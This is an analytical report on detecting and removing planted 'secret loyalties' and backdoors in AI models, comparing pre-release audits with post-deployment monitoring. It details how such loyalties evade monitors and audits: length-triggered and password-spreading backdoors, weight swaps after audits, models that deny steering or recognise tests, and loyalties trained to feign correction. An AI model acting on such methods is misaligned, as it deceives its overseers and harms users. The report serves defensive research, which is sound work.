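No developer has publicly reported finding a secret loyalty in its records. Users made both Grok cases public. xAI said in July 2025 that it had "spotted" the problem, but its statement came four days after Willison had written about it.

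### The cases nobody noticed

The known cases were found because they were conspicuous or because people already suspected a bias. Grok displayed its searches for Musk's posts, and the altered prompt made it bring up South Africa with users who were discussing baseball. Researchers tested Chinese models on Tibet and Taiwan because bias on those topics was widely suspected. Neither obvious signs nor prior suspicion would help detect a model that ranks one supplier slightly too high, or one that writes weaker code for a customer nobody thought to test.

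The public record can't provide a detection rate, because it includes only the loyalties that people noticed, and a rate also requires the number they missed. Albergotti writes that no solid evidence has ever confirmed the fear of hidden backdoors in Chinese models. We would expect this lack of evidence if there were no backdoors, but also if they were well hidden.

Outsiders studying released models also have no confirmed answer to check their findings against. They can show what Grok and DeepSeek do and under what conditions, but they can only infer where the behavior came from unless somebody inside the company explains it or the training records become available.

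## Who checks for secret loyalties now, and at what stage?

If a company keeps its model's weights private, only that company can look for a secret loyalty at every stage, because only it has the training data, the checkpoints and the usage records. Anthropic's published risk reports concentrate on a related danger, a model that has acquired bad aims by accident. Some of the checks in them might also catch a planted loyalty, but they weren't designed to.

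### What developers report

Anthropic began with models it had already deployed. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed those deployed as of summer 2025 and concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of these models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a similar assessment of one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, in its *Sabotage Risk Report*. The company used pre-release alignment tests to argue that the model had no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, only limited misalignment in some contexts. It made the same argument that month in its broader *Risk Report* (2026). But NDTV quotes the company as expecting backdoors from intentional data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". Most narrow loyalties would be just as hard to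 catch, so Anthropic's conclusion about coherent goals offers little reassurance about something like the Norvane assistant.

Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers the monitoring of training data and a red-team exercise that tested the monitoring of reinforcement learning, the stage where a model learns from scores. Anthropic also considered six ways the model might cause serious harm, including poisoning the training data of future models and planting backdoors in code to help those models.

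The executive's research model could use both methods to pass on its loyalty. Monitoring that stops a misaligned model from tampering with training data might therefore stop a secretly loyal one too. Such monitoring would be less likely to block a dataset that the executive had openly approved.

The other companies' practice is harder to establish. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reviews what AI companies disclose about handing their research over to AI agents. Its authors work at Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment for OpenAI's system card. The paper cites those tests, and reports from Anthropic and Meta, as evidence that models increasingly recognise evaluations and behave differently in them. For Google DeepMind it cites plans, such as a June 2026 roadmap for controlling AI agents, and it cites no safety report from xAI.

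They don't mention any company testing for loyalty to a particular principal. But their subject was the automation of research, so some companies may have run such tests.

### Checks on models in internal use

Companies publish model reports when they release a model to the public. Pistillo and colleagues point out that these reports don't cover the work AI agents do inside the company. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. A report published at release would also come too late for the executive's research model, which could have been at work for months by then.

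Other AI systems do most of the monitoring of these agents. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, they flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, or roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that people review between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its internal coding sessions.

People see a larger share of the serious misconduct than these fractions suggest, because the monitors pick out the most worrying cases. But a monitor can only flag what it recognises as misconduct. If the research model toned down a warning in a memo to the board, the transcript might look like ordinary editing.

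After a monitor flags something, a person still has to act on it. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. A large incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to read, though a company would presumably work faster in an emergency.

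Human approval of important decisions may not help much either. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour, then had them advise people. This is close to what a secretly loyal adviser would do. People chose the favoured option 86 per cent of the time, but Pistillo and colleagues don't say how often people chose it without a biased agent. If the effect is large, the executive's research model could steer decisions even if a person approved each one.

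Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how well the whole review system works by planting known flaws, such as a backdoored code change, and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security uses a similar test, adding fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo has already tested automated monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

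Companies can test their alignment evaluations in the same way, by planting a misaligned model and checking whether the evaluations flag it. Anthropic's auditors caught the models that Treutlein and colleagues trained to sabotage overtly. More recently, Pistillo and colleagues reported that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish deliberately misaligned models, including one called "Hacker-Opus", from production models. A company that relied on the same evaluations to find a secret loyalty would have little reason to trust a clean result.

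### What outside evaluators get to see

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, independently reviewed Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report*. According to the report, METR received all the text that Anthropic had removed from the public version and could comment on whether the removals were appropriate. Anthropic's own Stress-Testing Team had the same access. METR could therefore check the company's full argument, but reading a report doesn't allow an evaluator to search the training data or run a white-box audit.

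In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary and has no legal force.

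In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues call it the most extensive independent assessment to date, but they don't say whether it resulted from the September commitment. Redactions covered most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety work was dropped midway.

Evaluators looking for a secret loyalty would need more than METR appears to have had. The audits described earlier worked best when auditors had the training data, the weights and a clean earlier version of the model. Evaluators would also need enough time to follow up false leads, and permission to choose their own questions, because a company that can narrow the scope partway through can remove the question that would expose the loyalty.

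### What the law requires

Most of the current rules require companies to report on risks. They don't require anyone to look specifically for a secret loyalty.

- **European Union.** Companies that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which accompanies the EU AI Act, have committed to sharing safety and security reports on their models with the EU's AI Office.
- **California.** The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports. A further law, approved in September 2026, concerns independent verification organisations.
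- **New York.** The RAISE Act imposes similar duties on developers of frontier models from January 2027.
- **Illinois.** An audit duty begins in 2028.

Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed rules mostly don't require government assessors or embedded evaluators to examine how companies hand research over to AI agents. Two bills introduced in Congress in July 2026 would grant emergency powers for responding after something goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act would give these powers to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

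California's 2025 act comes close to covering deliberate tampering. It requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders. This would cover an engineer who secretly altered a checkpoint. It might not cover a chief executive who had the authority to order the training that installed the loyalty, because the company might then have authorised the change.

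These laws also focus on catastrophic risks. A research model that helped an executive seize control of a government might fall under them, but a purchasing assistant that cost cities money probably wouldn't. Ordinary fraud laws might apply to the assistant, but only after someone discovered what it was doing.

### What researchers recommend

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to test companies' defences by attacking them. They base this proposal on a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The weaknesses it exposed helped bring about what later became US Cyber Command.

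Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, while private security firms, starting with various levels of access, would try to sabotage or subvert a model. The work would be split this way because few teams are good at both. The firms would work on replicas, since corrupting a real training run could waste millions of dollars. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and a few more in the second. By the third, the exercises could become compulsory for AI developers with large federal contracts.

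Exercises like these could show how many planted loyalties a company's checks miss, which public cases can't. But the attackers would have to try planting loyalties as well as simple backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne also aren't sure how anyone could test poisoning during pretraining, because later training might remove it. They want the results classified so that real attackers can't learn from them. Companies would receive anonymised lessons, but buyers wouldn't learn how well a particular company had done.

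Banerjee and Aarne's second proposal is a set of voluntary security standards from NIST, the US standards agency, with three levels of protection. The lowest would protect against groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million. The highest would protect against a state operation with 1,000 people, several years and close to $1 billion. The standards would also let users verify which model and system prompt they are using. Banerjee and Aarne think the higher levels need further research first.

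They also recommend a centre where AI companies and security agencies could share intelligence about attacks. Companies would need explicit legal protection to take part, since the details of a poisoning attack might count as competitively sensitive information under antitrust law. They propose three government research programmes, one of which would run auditing games and try to develop ways of removing a backdoor through training without first finding it.

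In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues want companies to include tests for specific principals in their internal audits. Lamerton and Roger's results support this, because their audits did better when the auditor knew who the principal was. An internal audit team could start with the company's own executives, a short list of people whose interests the team knows well.

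Kwon and colleagues also want governments to get their evaluation tools from someone other than the developer of the model being tested. They cite an experiment by Bowers and colleagues (2026) in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier that screens for harmful content. An attacker who can corrupt a model's training may also be able to corrupt the tool that monitors the model.

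### Can a company audit its own leadership?

Most of these measures assume that the company wants to find a secret loyalty. If the chief executive installed it, the people running the audit work for the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as examples of what can happen when powerful people aren't accountable. Volkswagen is perhaps the closest parallel because it cheated on emissions tests, which outsiders relied on to judge its cars.

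One reply is that executives can't easily act alone. Banerjee and Aarne note that an executive's actions are more visible within the organisation than those of a junior engineer who works on training every day. An executive would traditionally have needed several engineers to prepare the data and run the training, and any of them could have refused or told somebody.

This protection weakens as AI does more of the work. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee expects an attacker to direct an automated AI researcher to install a loyalty. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. People still supervise that work and approve its results, but an executive who could instruct such a system privately might not need an engineer's help.

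Banerjee sees an advantage for defenders when an attacker uses an AI researcher, because the attacker has to tell it what to do. Defenders could search conversation logs for that instruction instead of trying to detect the loyalty in a model's output. A request to make a model loyal to the chief executive should be much easier to recognise than a slightly biased memo. But the executive must not be able to delete the logs, use a system that doesn't keep them, or choose who reads them. An embedded evaluator with access to the logs might learn more than one who only tested the finished model.

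Kwon and colleagues recommend "zero-trust" controls on the training systems, under which nobody gets access because of their position, and they explicitly include executives. An executive may be able to pressure or dismiss the people who approve changes, so these controls work better if somebody outside the company also sees each request.

An executive can fire the company's own auditors but not outside evaluators. However, the company can restrict what outside evaluators see unless the law gives them a right to it. Pistillo and colleagues think voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run, and METR's experience at Anthropic supports that view. Banerjee also counts government officials among the people a model might be secretly loyal to. If a government agency were the only evaluator and reported to such an official, it would have the same conflict of interest as the company's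 auditors.

Customers can protect themselves without the developer's cooperation. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the US government buy models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so that its employees can use each company's AI to check the others' work. This relies on Banerjee's argument that different companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty. An executive at one company has no control over another company's training, although poisoned data on the public web could end up in both companies' training data.

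A city could do the same with its electrical contracts by giving every set of bids to a second assistant from another company and having someone examine the cases where only one assistant ranked Norvane first. The city would pay for two assistants, but it wouldn't need access to either model's weights or have to guess what activates a secret loyalty. The method doesn't help with the executive's research model, because outsiders never see the memos it edits or the training data it selects.

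## Which stage catches an installed loyalty sooner, and with how much harm done?

No published experiment seems to have screened a secretly loyal model and then deployed it to see when anyone noticed. Lamerton and Roger only audited their Qwen models, and the people who studied Grok and DeepSeek worked on models already in use. Any comparison of the two stages has to combine results from different experiments with assumed numbers.

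### One rare loyalty at both stages

Suppose the activation condition occurs in one of every 10 million conversations, and the loyalty then acts 70 per cent of the time. Before release, the company runs 100,000 ordinary test conversations. The chance that the loyalty acts in at least one of them is 0.7 per cent, and somebody would still have to recognise it.

After release, the model handles 100 million conversations a day. The condition now occurs about ten times a day, and the model acts on the loyalty about seven times. Suppose the company reviews 1 per cent of conversations, chosen at random, and recognises 10 per cent of the loyal acts it reviews. It then catches one act in 1,000, so the first catch takes about 143 days on average. There is a 50 per cent chance that it comes within 99 days and a 5 per cent chance that it takes more than 428.

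The average number of acts up to the first catch is

1 ÷ (share reviewed × share recognised) = 1 ÷ (0.01 × 0.10) = 1,000

Neither the amount of traffic nor the rarity of the condition appears in this formula, so heavier traffic makes the first catch come sooner without reducing the harm done by then. If the model handled only 1 million conversations a day, the loyalty would act about once a fortnight and the first catch would take 39 years, but it would still come after about 1,000 acts.

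The company can reduce the harm by reviewing more conversations or recognising more of the loyal acts. If an automated monitor reviewed every conversation and still recognised 10 per cent of the loyal acts, the first catch would come after about ten acts, which would take a day and a half. Reviewing more conversations also produces more false alarms. If the review wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, reviewing 1 per cent of the traffic produces 1,000 false alarms a day, and reviewing all of it produces 100,000.

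Even at the lower rate, staff would have reviewed about 143,000 false alarms before the real one arrived. Reviewing 1,000 alarms a day at 15 minutes each would take about 31 full-time staff. The 10 per cent recognition rate has to cover these reviewers as well as the monitor, because a correct flag achieves nothing if a tired reviewer dismisses it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work, and Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated its own human review step.

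Screening and review can partly replace each other. A screen that catches half of secret loyalties before release cuts the expected number of disloyal acts from 1,000 to 500. Doubling the share of conversations reviewed also halves that number, but it doubles the false alarms for as long as the model is in use.

### What a correct guess changes

The result reverses if the auditor guesses the condition and writes test conversations that meet it. Three such conversations have a 97 per cent chance of triggering the loyalty at least once. If the auditor, like the reviewers, recognises only 10 per cent of loyal acts, 42 conversations give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loyalty. The company could run them in an afternoon, before the loyalty harmed anyone.

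The guess doesn't have to be exact. With 100,000 tests and the same poor recognition, the auditor has a 95 per cent chance of catching the loyalty if the condition occurs in about one test in 2,300. That rate is over 4,000 times higher than in ordinary use. An auditor of the purchasing assistant could reach it without suspecting Norvane. If one test in 50 concerned electrical equipment, and one in 40 of those included a Norvane bid, the condition would occur in one test in 2,000.

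Two experiments suggest that a correct guess helps less than this arithmetic implies. In one, Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing when they knew the condition but not the principal.

The other experiment, in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), tests a way of bringing out hidden behaviour by fine-tuning a limited number of a model's parameters. The researchers first checked 13 models from AuditBench with prompts meant to trigger each model's planted behaviour. Only seven showed the behaviour in more than half of their answers and clearly more often than a control model did. The fine-tuning method worked on all seven, but an auditor who guessed the right trigger for one of the other six might have seen too little of the behaviour to be sure. A loyalty that is this unreliable in tests may also be unreliable after release, which would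 reduce its harm.

### The three examples

The coding assistant with the copper-heron backdoor is the most likely to be caught before release. Ordinary tests will never contain the trigger phrase, but Microsoft's scanner detected most backdoors of this kind without being given the phrase.

After release, the trigger phrase will occur only when the attacker uses it, but the attacker then has to put it in the model's input, where the company can look for it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes such a defence for models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The company that hosts the model intercepts each input and examines the model's internal activity for signs of an unknown trigger. It then locates the trigger in the input and uses it to remove the backdoor. Davidson's research note for Forethought suggests training a smaller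 model on data without the trigger and watching for inputs where the two models' predictions differ by an unusual amount. Either method could expose the backdoor the first time somebody uses it. But if the check runs only after the model has answered, the faulty line may already be in a customer's login code.

How soon the purchasing assistant's loyalty is caught depends on whether anyone counts results by supplier. Reviewers who read conversations one at a time would first catch it after about 1,000 unfair rankings, as in the worked case. A count could be much faster. If an honest assistant would rank Norvane first in 30 per cent of Norvane's bids and the loyal one does so in 79 per cent, about 25 bids will usually show the difference, even if the company runs the same count for 1,000 suppliers. By then the assistant would have favoured Norvane about 17 times. The company would still have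 to rule out that Norvane had made better offers.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a test model with a similar loyalty. When the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer and the user asks about GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, the model steers them towards renting from a fictional provider called Bird Labs. It denies this when asked, and it treats free users as the original model would. A team that screened this model without the enterprise label would see no sign of the loyalty, however many questions it asked. Records from real enterprise customers would include the label automatically.

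The executive's research model is the hardest of the three to catch at either stage, and the one for which catching it early matters most. It has many opportunities to act on its loyalty, so ordinary tests could reveal it, unless the model recognises them as tests. A company that has kept an earlier version could also try the method in *Distill to Detect* (2026), which targets biases too faint to see in a model's text. The method trains a small add-on to reproduce the difference between the earlier version and the suspect model. With the add-on, the bias shows openly in the model's text. Such biases are simpler than a broad loyalty, so the method may not work on one.

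Review during internal use offers little protection against this model. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, people read roughly one transcript in one to two million. If the monitors flagged toned-down memos no more often than other documents, and people recognised 10 per cent of the loyal acts they read, the first catch would come after 10 to 20 million acts. A monitor that could detect such editing would catch the loyalty far sooner, but nobody has shown that one exists.

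### Harm that a later catch can't undo

Counting disloyal acts makes sense as a measure of harm when each does a similar amount of damage and somebody can repair it. A city that learns it bought the wrong electrical transformers, for example, can at least change supplier. Other harms would continue after the loyalty is detected, or be complete before then.

After a company publishes a model's weights, it can issue a warning and a corrected version, but it can't change the copies on other people's machines. Some users will never hear of the warning, and the company has no records of what their copies did. Only checks made before publication can therefore protect every user of an open-weight model.

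A secretly loyal model may also need to act only once. If the executive's model could secure control of a company or government with a single act, the review in the worked case would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing it, and would probably notice it only afterwards. To prevent the act, the company would have to block it as it happened. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says that robust monitoring can restrict a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions, though an attacker with access to the training pipeline could corrupt the monitor as well.

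Banerjee and Aarne describe an invented case in which many small acts become impossible to undo. In late 2028, Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of a popular coding agent, which then adds subtle flaws to American software. The flaws are too rare to stand out from those in other AI-written code. The AI company discovers the backdoor nine months later, but nobody can tell which code is safe, so government and industry have to rewrite years of work.

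Davidson is most worried about a loyalty that passes to later models. He expects this to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A loyal model doing most of a company's research could then tamper with the development of its successors before the public had used any of them. Pistillo and colleagues describe the same cycle for models that are misaligned by accident. They report that AI agents already generate and filter training data and supply some of the scores that later models learn from, so opportunities to tamper already exist, whether or not today's models can exploit them.

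Davidson also describes a version with a password. An insider waits until the model is in use inside the company, then puts the password into the code base or a system prompt. Each running copy of the model that reads the password becomes loyal and passes the password on to the copies it works with. Auditors who tested the model before internal use would have missed the loyalty unless they found the password. But once the password spreads, the same string appears in many places, and a monitor could search for strings repeated in this way.

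Auditors who miss a loyalty in one model may still catch it in models trained on its outputs. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) examines such "students", whose teachers were 14 AuditBench models with planted quirks. Given three answers, an auditor that didn't know the quirks described them at least partly correctly in 78 per cent of attempts on the students, compared with 38 per cent on the teachers. Given 50 answers to direct questions, it described the quirks exactly more often on the teachers (62 per cent) than on the students (49 per cent).

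A company could therefore train a student from a suspect model just to question the student. It would need to interpret the results carefully, because the auditor rarely cleared a model that had no quirk when the researchers' instructions forbade the models to deny having goals.

### When a clean result stops holding

All of this assumes that the model in service is the one the company tested. The audit result no longer applies if somebody later replaces the weights or changes the system prompt, which is how xAI explained Grok's replies about South Africa. Reading the prompt may not reveal such a change. *Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies* describes a loyalty clause hidden in an innocent-looking prompt as more plausible than one written in plain text.

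Later fine-tuning can install a loyalty or complete one that an attacker has begun. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, some poisoned datasets had no effect alone but produced a backdoor together. A company that audited the model after training it on only the first dataset would correctly find no backdoor at that point.

A backdoor can also lie dormant in the same weights that the company tested. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes MetaBackdoor, an attack by researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo whose trigger is the length of the input. An ordinary conversation can reach that length. In one demonstration, the model tried to email the conversation history to an outsider in 75 per cent of trials once the conversation exceeded 700 tokens.

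Three existing defences either missed this attack or caught it by accident. An auditor who knows about the technique can look for it by asking for the same thing at different lengths, such as 500 and 5,000 tokens. But every audit has a maximum length, and an attacker who knows it can set the trigger just beyond it. Usage records don't have that limit, because some real conversations will be longer than any test.

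### Plans A, B and C

Davidson sorts companies' defences into three plans, according to how well they protect the path from training data to the model in service.

| | Audits the trained model | Prevents anyone swapping the model or its prompt | Keeps tamper-proof records of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

In January 2026, Davidson suspected that the leading companies were on Plan C. If so, an attacker would have little reason to poison training data, because it would probably be easier to train a loyal model separately and substitute it for the one that had passed the audit. Better pre-deployment audits wouldn't catch the swapped-in model, since nobody audits it before it goes into service. Post-deployment auditing still might, because it examines the model that customers are using.

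Companies can guard against such a swap with a hash, which is a checksum that nobody knows a practical way to reproduce from a different file. A check could work like this:

1. At the end of the audit, the auditor calculates the hash of the tested weights and adds a digital signature that others can verify but can't forge.
2. Before a server loads the model, it calculates the hash of its own copy and compares it with the signed one.
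3. If the two differ, the server refuses to load the model and alerts somebody outside the team that runs it.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints in this way and verifying their origin at every stage of development. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the auditor tested, so a model with a loyalty the audit missed will pass every check. The system prompt and any add-on weights need their own hashes. Companies often compress a model before deploying it, which changes its hash, so the auditor should test the compressed version. The server is the weakest point, because an insider who controls its software could make it report the right hash while running another model.

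Under Plan B, the attacker must get the loyalty past an audit, and the company has no reliable record of the model's training data. Davidson expects Plan B to be insufficient eventually, but thinks companies will most likely rely on it if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. He would therefore give about 55 per cent of additional research effort to Plan B, 40 per cent to Plan A and 5 per cent to Plan C.

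Plan A adds the training records. Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI systems capable enough to make it catastrophic could also speed up the engineering. This seems optimistic if the attacker is an executive, who could delay the project or keep some data outside it.

The records would be useful at both stages, but more useful after a loyalty has been caught. Before release, an auditor has to search trillions of words without knowing what to look for. Once a city has shown that the purchasing assistant favours Norvane, investigators can search the training data for that name, find out who added the relevant examples, and check which other models learned from them. If the attacker used something like Phantom Transfer, the name may not appear in the data, but investigators could still list every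 dataset that entered training between the last clean checkpoint and the first loyal one.

### Removing a loyalty

If a company finds a loyalty before release, it can discard the model and train again from a clean checkpoint, which is simple but expensive. If an attacker inserted the loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long run, the company would lose about three months of work. If it finds the loyalty after release, it also has to replace a product that customers depend on and examine every model that learned from the loyal one.

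Removing the loyalty from the existing weights would be cheaper. Catching it after release helps with this because it can reveal the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) studies a defender who knows the trigger and has the weights, but has neither the original model nor the training data. The defender can write as many triggered prompts as needed, then edit the weights so that the model answers as if the trigger were absent. A company that has just caught the copper-heron backdoor is in much the same position. The approach fits the purchasing assistant less well, since nobody can remove the supplier's name from a set of bids and expect the same answer.

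Before release, the company usually has to remove a secret loyalty without having found it, and ordinary training on clean data doesn't do this reliably. Backdoors have survived safety training, and MetaBackdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

A more promising idea is to plant a second backdoor and train it out, in the hope that the unknown one disappears too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removal carries over, using six models of 1 to 8 billion weights and eight backdoors. In each backdoor, three unusual words made the model switch to French or German, change the mood or capitalisation of its text, or write a fixed sentence. The researchers then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time and measured the effect on the others.

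In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, training out the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the French one, while the same amount of training on clean text did not. But in every model, the two backdoors that wrote a fixed sentence largely survived the removal of the other kinds. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor also suppresses another when it changes the model's activations in much the same way as removing the other would. A defender would therefore want to plant a backdoor similar to the attacker's, but would not know what the attacker's was.

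*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes the same approach for people who receive a model from somebody else. Unlike the developer, who may not be able to, they can be sure of training last. Davidson lists moving last among the extra powers that might let defenders win under Plan B. An attacker with continuing access inside the company can wait for the defenders to finish and then insert the loyalty again, but can't change a copy that a customer has downloaded. However, each customer has to do the work separately, and most won't.

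No one has shown that any of these methods removes a secret loyalty. The research agenda still lists removing a loyalty without knowing its trigger as an open problem. A company that has seen the model act on its loyalty can repeat those conversations after the treatment, but one that hasn't can't tell whether the removal worked. Banerjee also expects attackers to train a model with a broad loyalty to resist later correction, including by pretending that the correction worked.

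### How Banerjee's advantages fare at each stage

Banerjee argues that loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, but doesn't distinguish between the stages. Besides the short list of principals, the argument rests on four advantages, not all of which favour early detection.

An attacker's method may leave traces that defenders can learn to recognise by using the same method themselves. Before release, they have to guess the method, and the LoyalLens probe's failure to transfer between principals suggests that a wrong guess could be useless. A loyalty found after release gives them a real example to study and use in screening the next model. The attacker also needs to check that the installation worked, which helps defenders mostly before release, when the attacker has to query the model on the company's own systems. After release, the attacker can check it as an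 ordinary customer.

The instructions that an attacker gives to an automated AI researcher could provide the earliest evidence, because they exist before the loyalty does. They remain useful after release only if the company still has them. In the worked case, the loyalty is first caught 143 days after release on average, and it may have been installed months earlier. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would usually have lost the instructions by then.

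Comparing models from different companies works better after release, because developers are unlikely to give a competitor their unreleased model, whereas any customer can buy access to two released ones. In the worked case, suppose a second company's model checked the same 1 per cent of conversations and helped reviewers recognise 70 per cent of loyal acts instead of 10 per cent. The first catch would then come after about 143 acts, or 20 days. The comparison would work well for rankings of bids, where the two models should mostly agree, but would be much less useful for memos, which two models without a secret loyalty might edit differently.

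Banerjee's remaining argument is that defenders have to catch each attacker only once. This argument is stronger before release, when an attacker who is caught has taken the risk for nothing. Catching an attacker after 1,000 loyal acts may be too late to deter anyone, particularly an executive who needs only one. Defenders also have to identify who planted the loyalty. A loyalty to Norvane shows who benefits, but an employee might have planted it without the company's knowledge, and defenders could settle that only with training records or logs.
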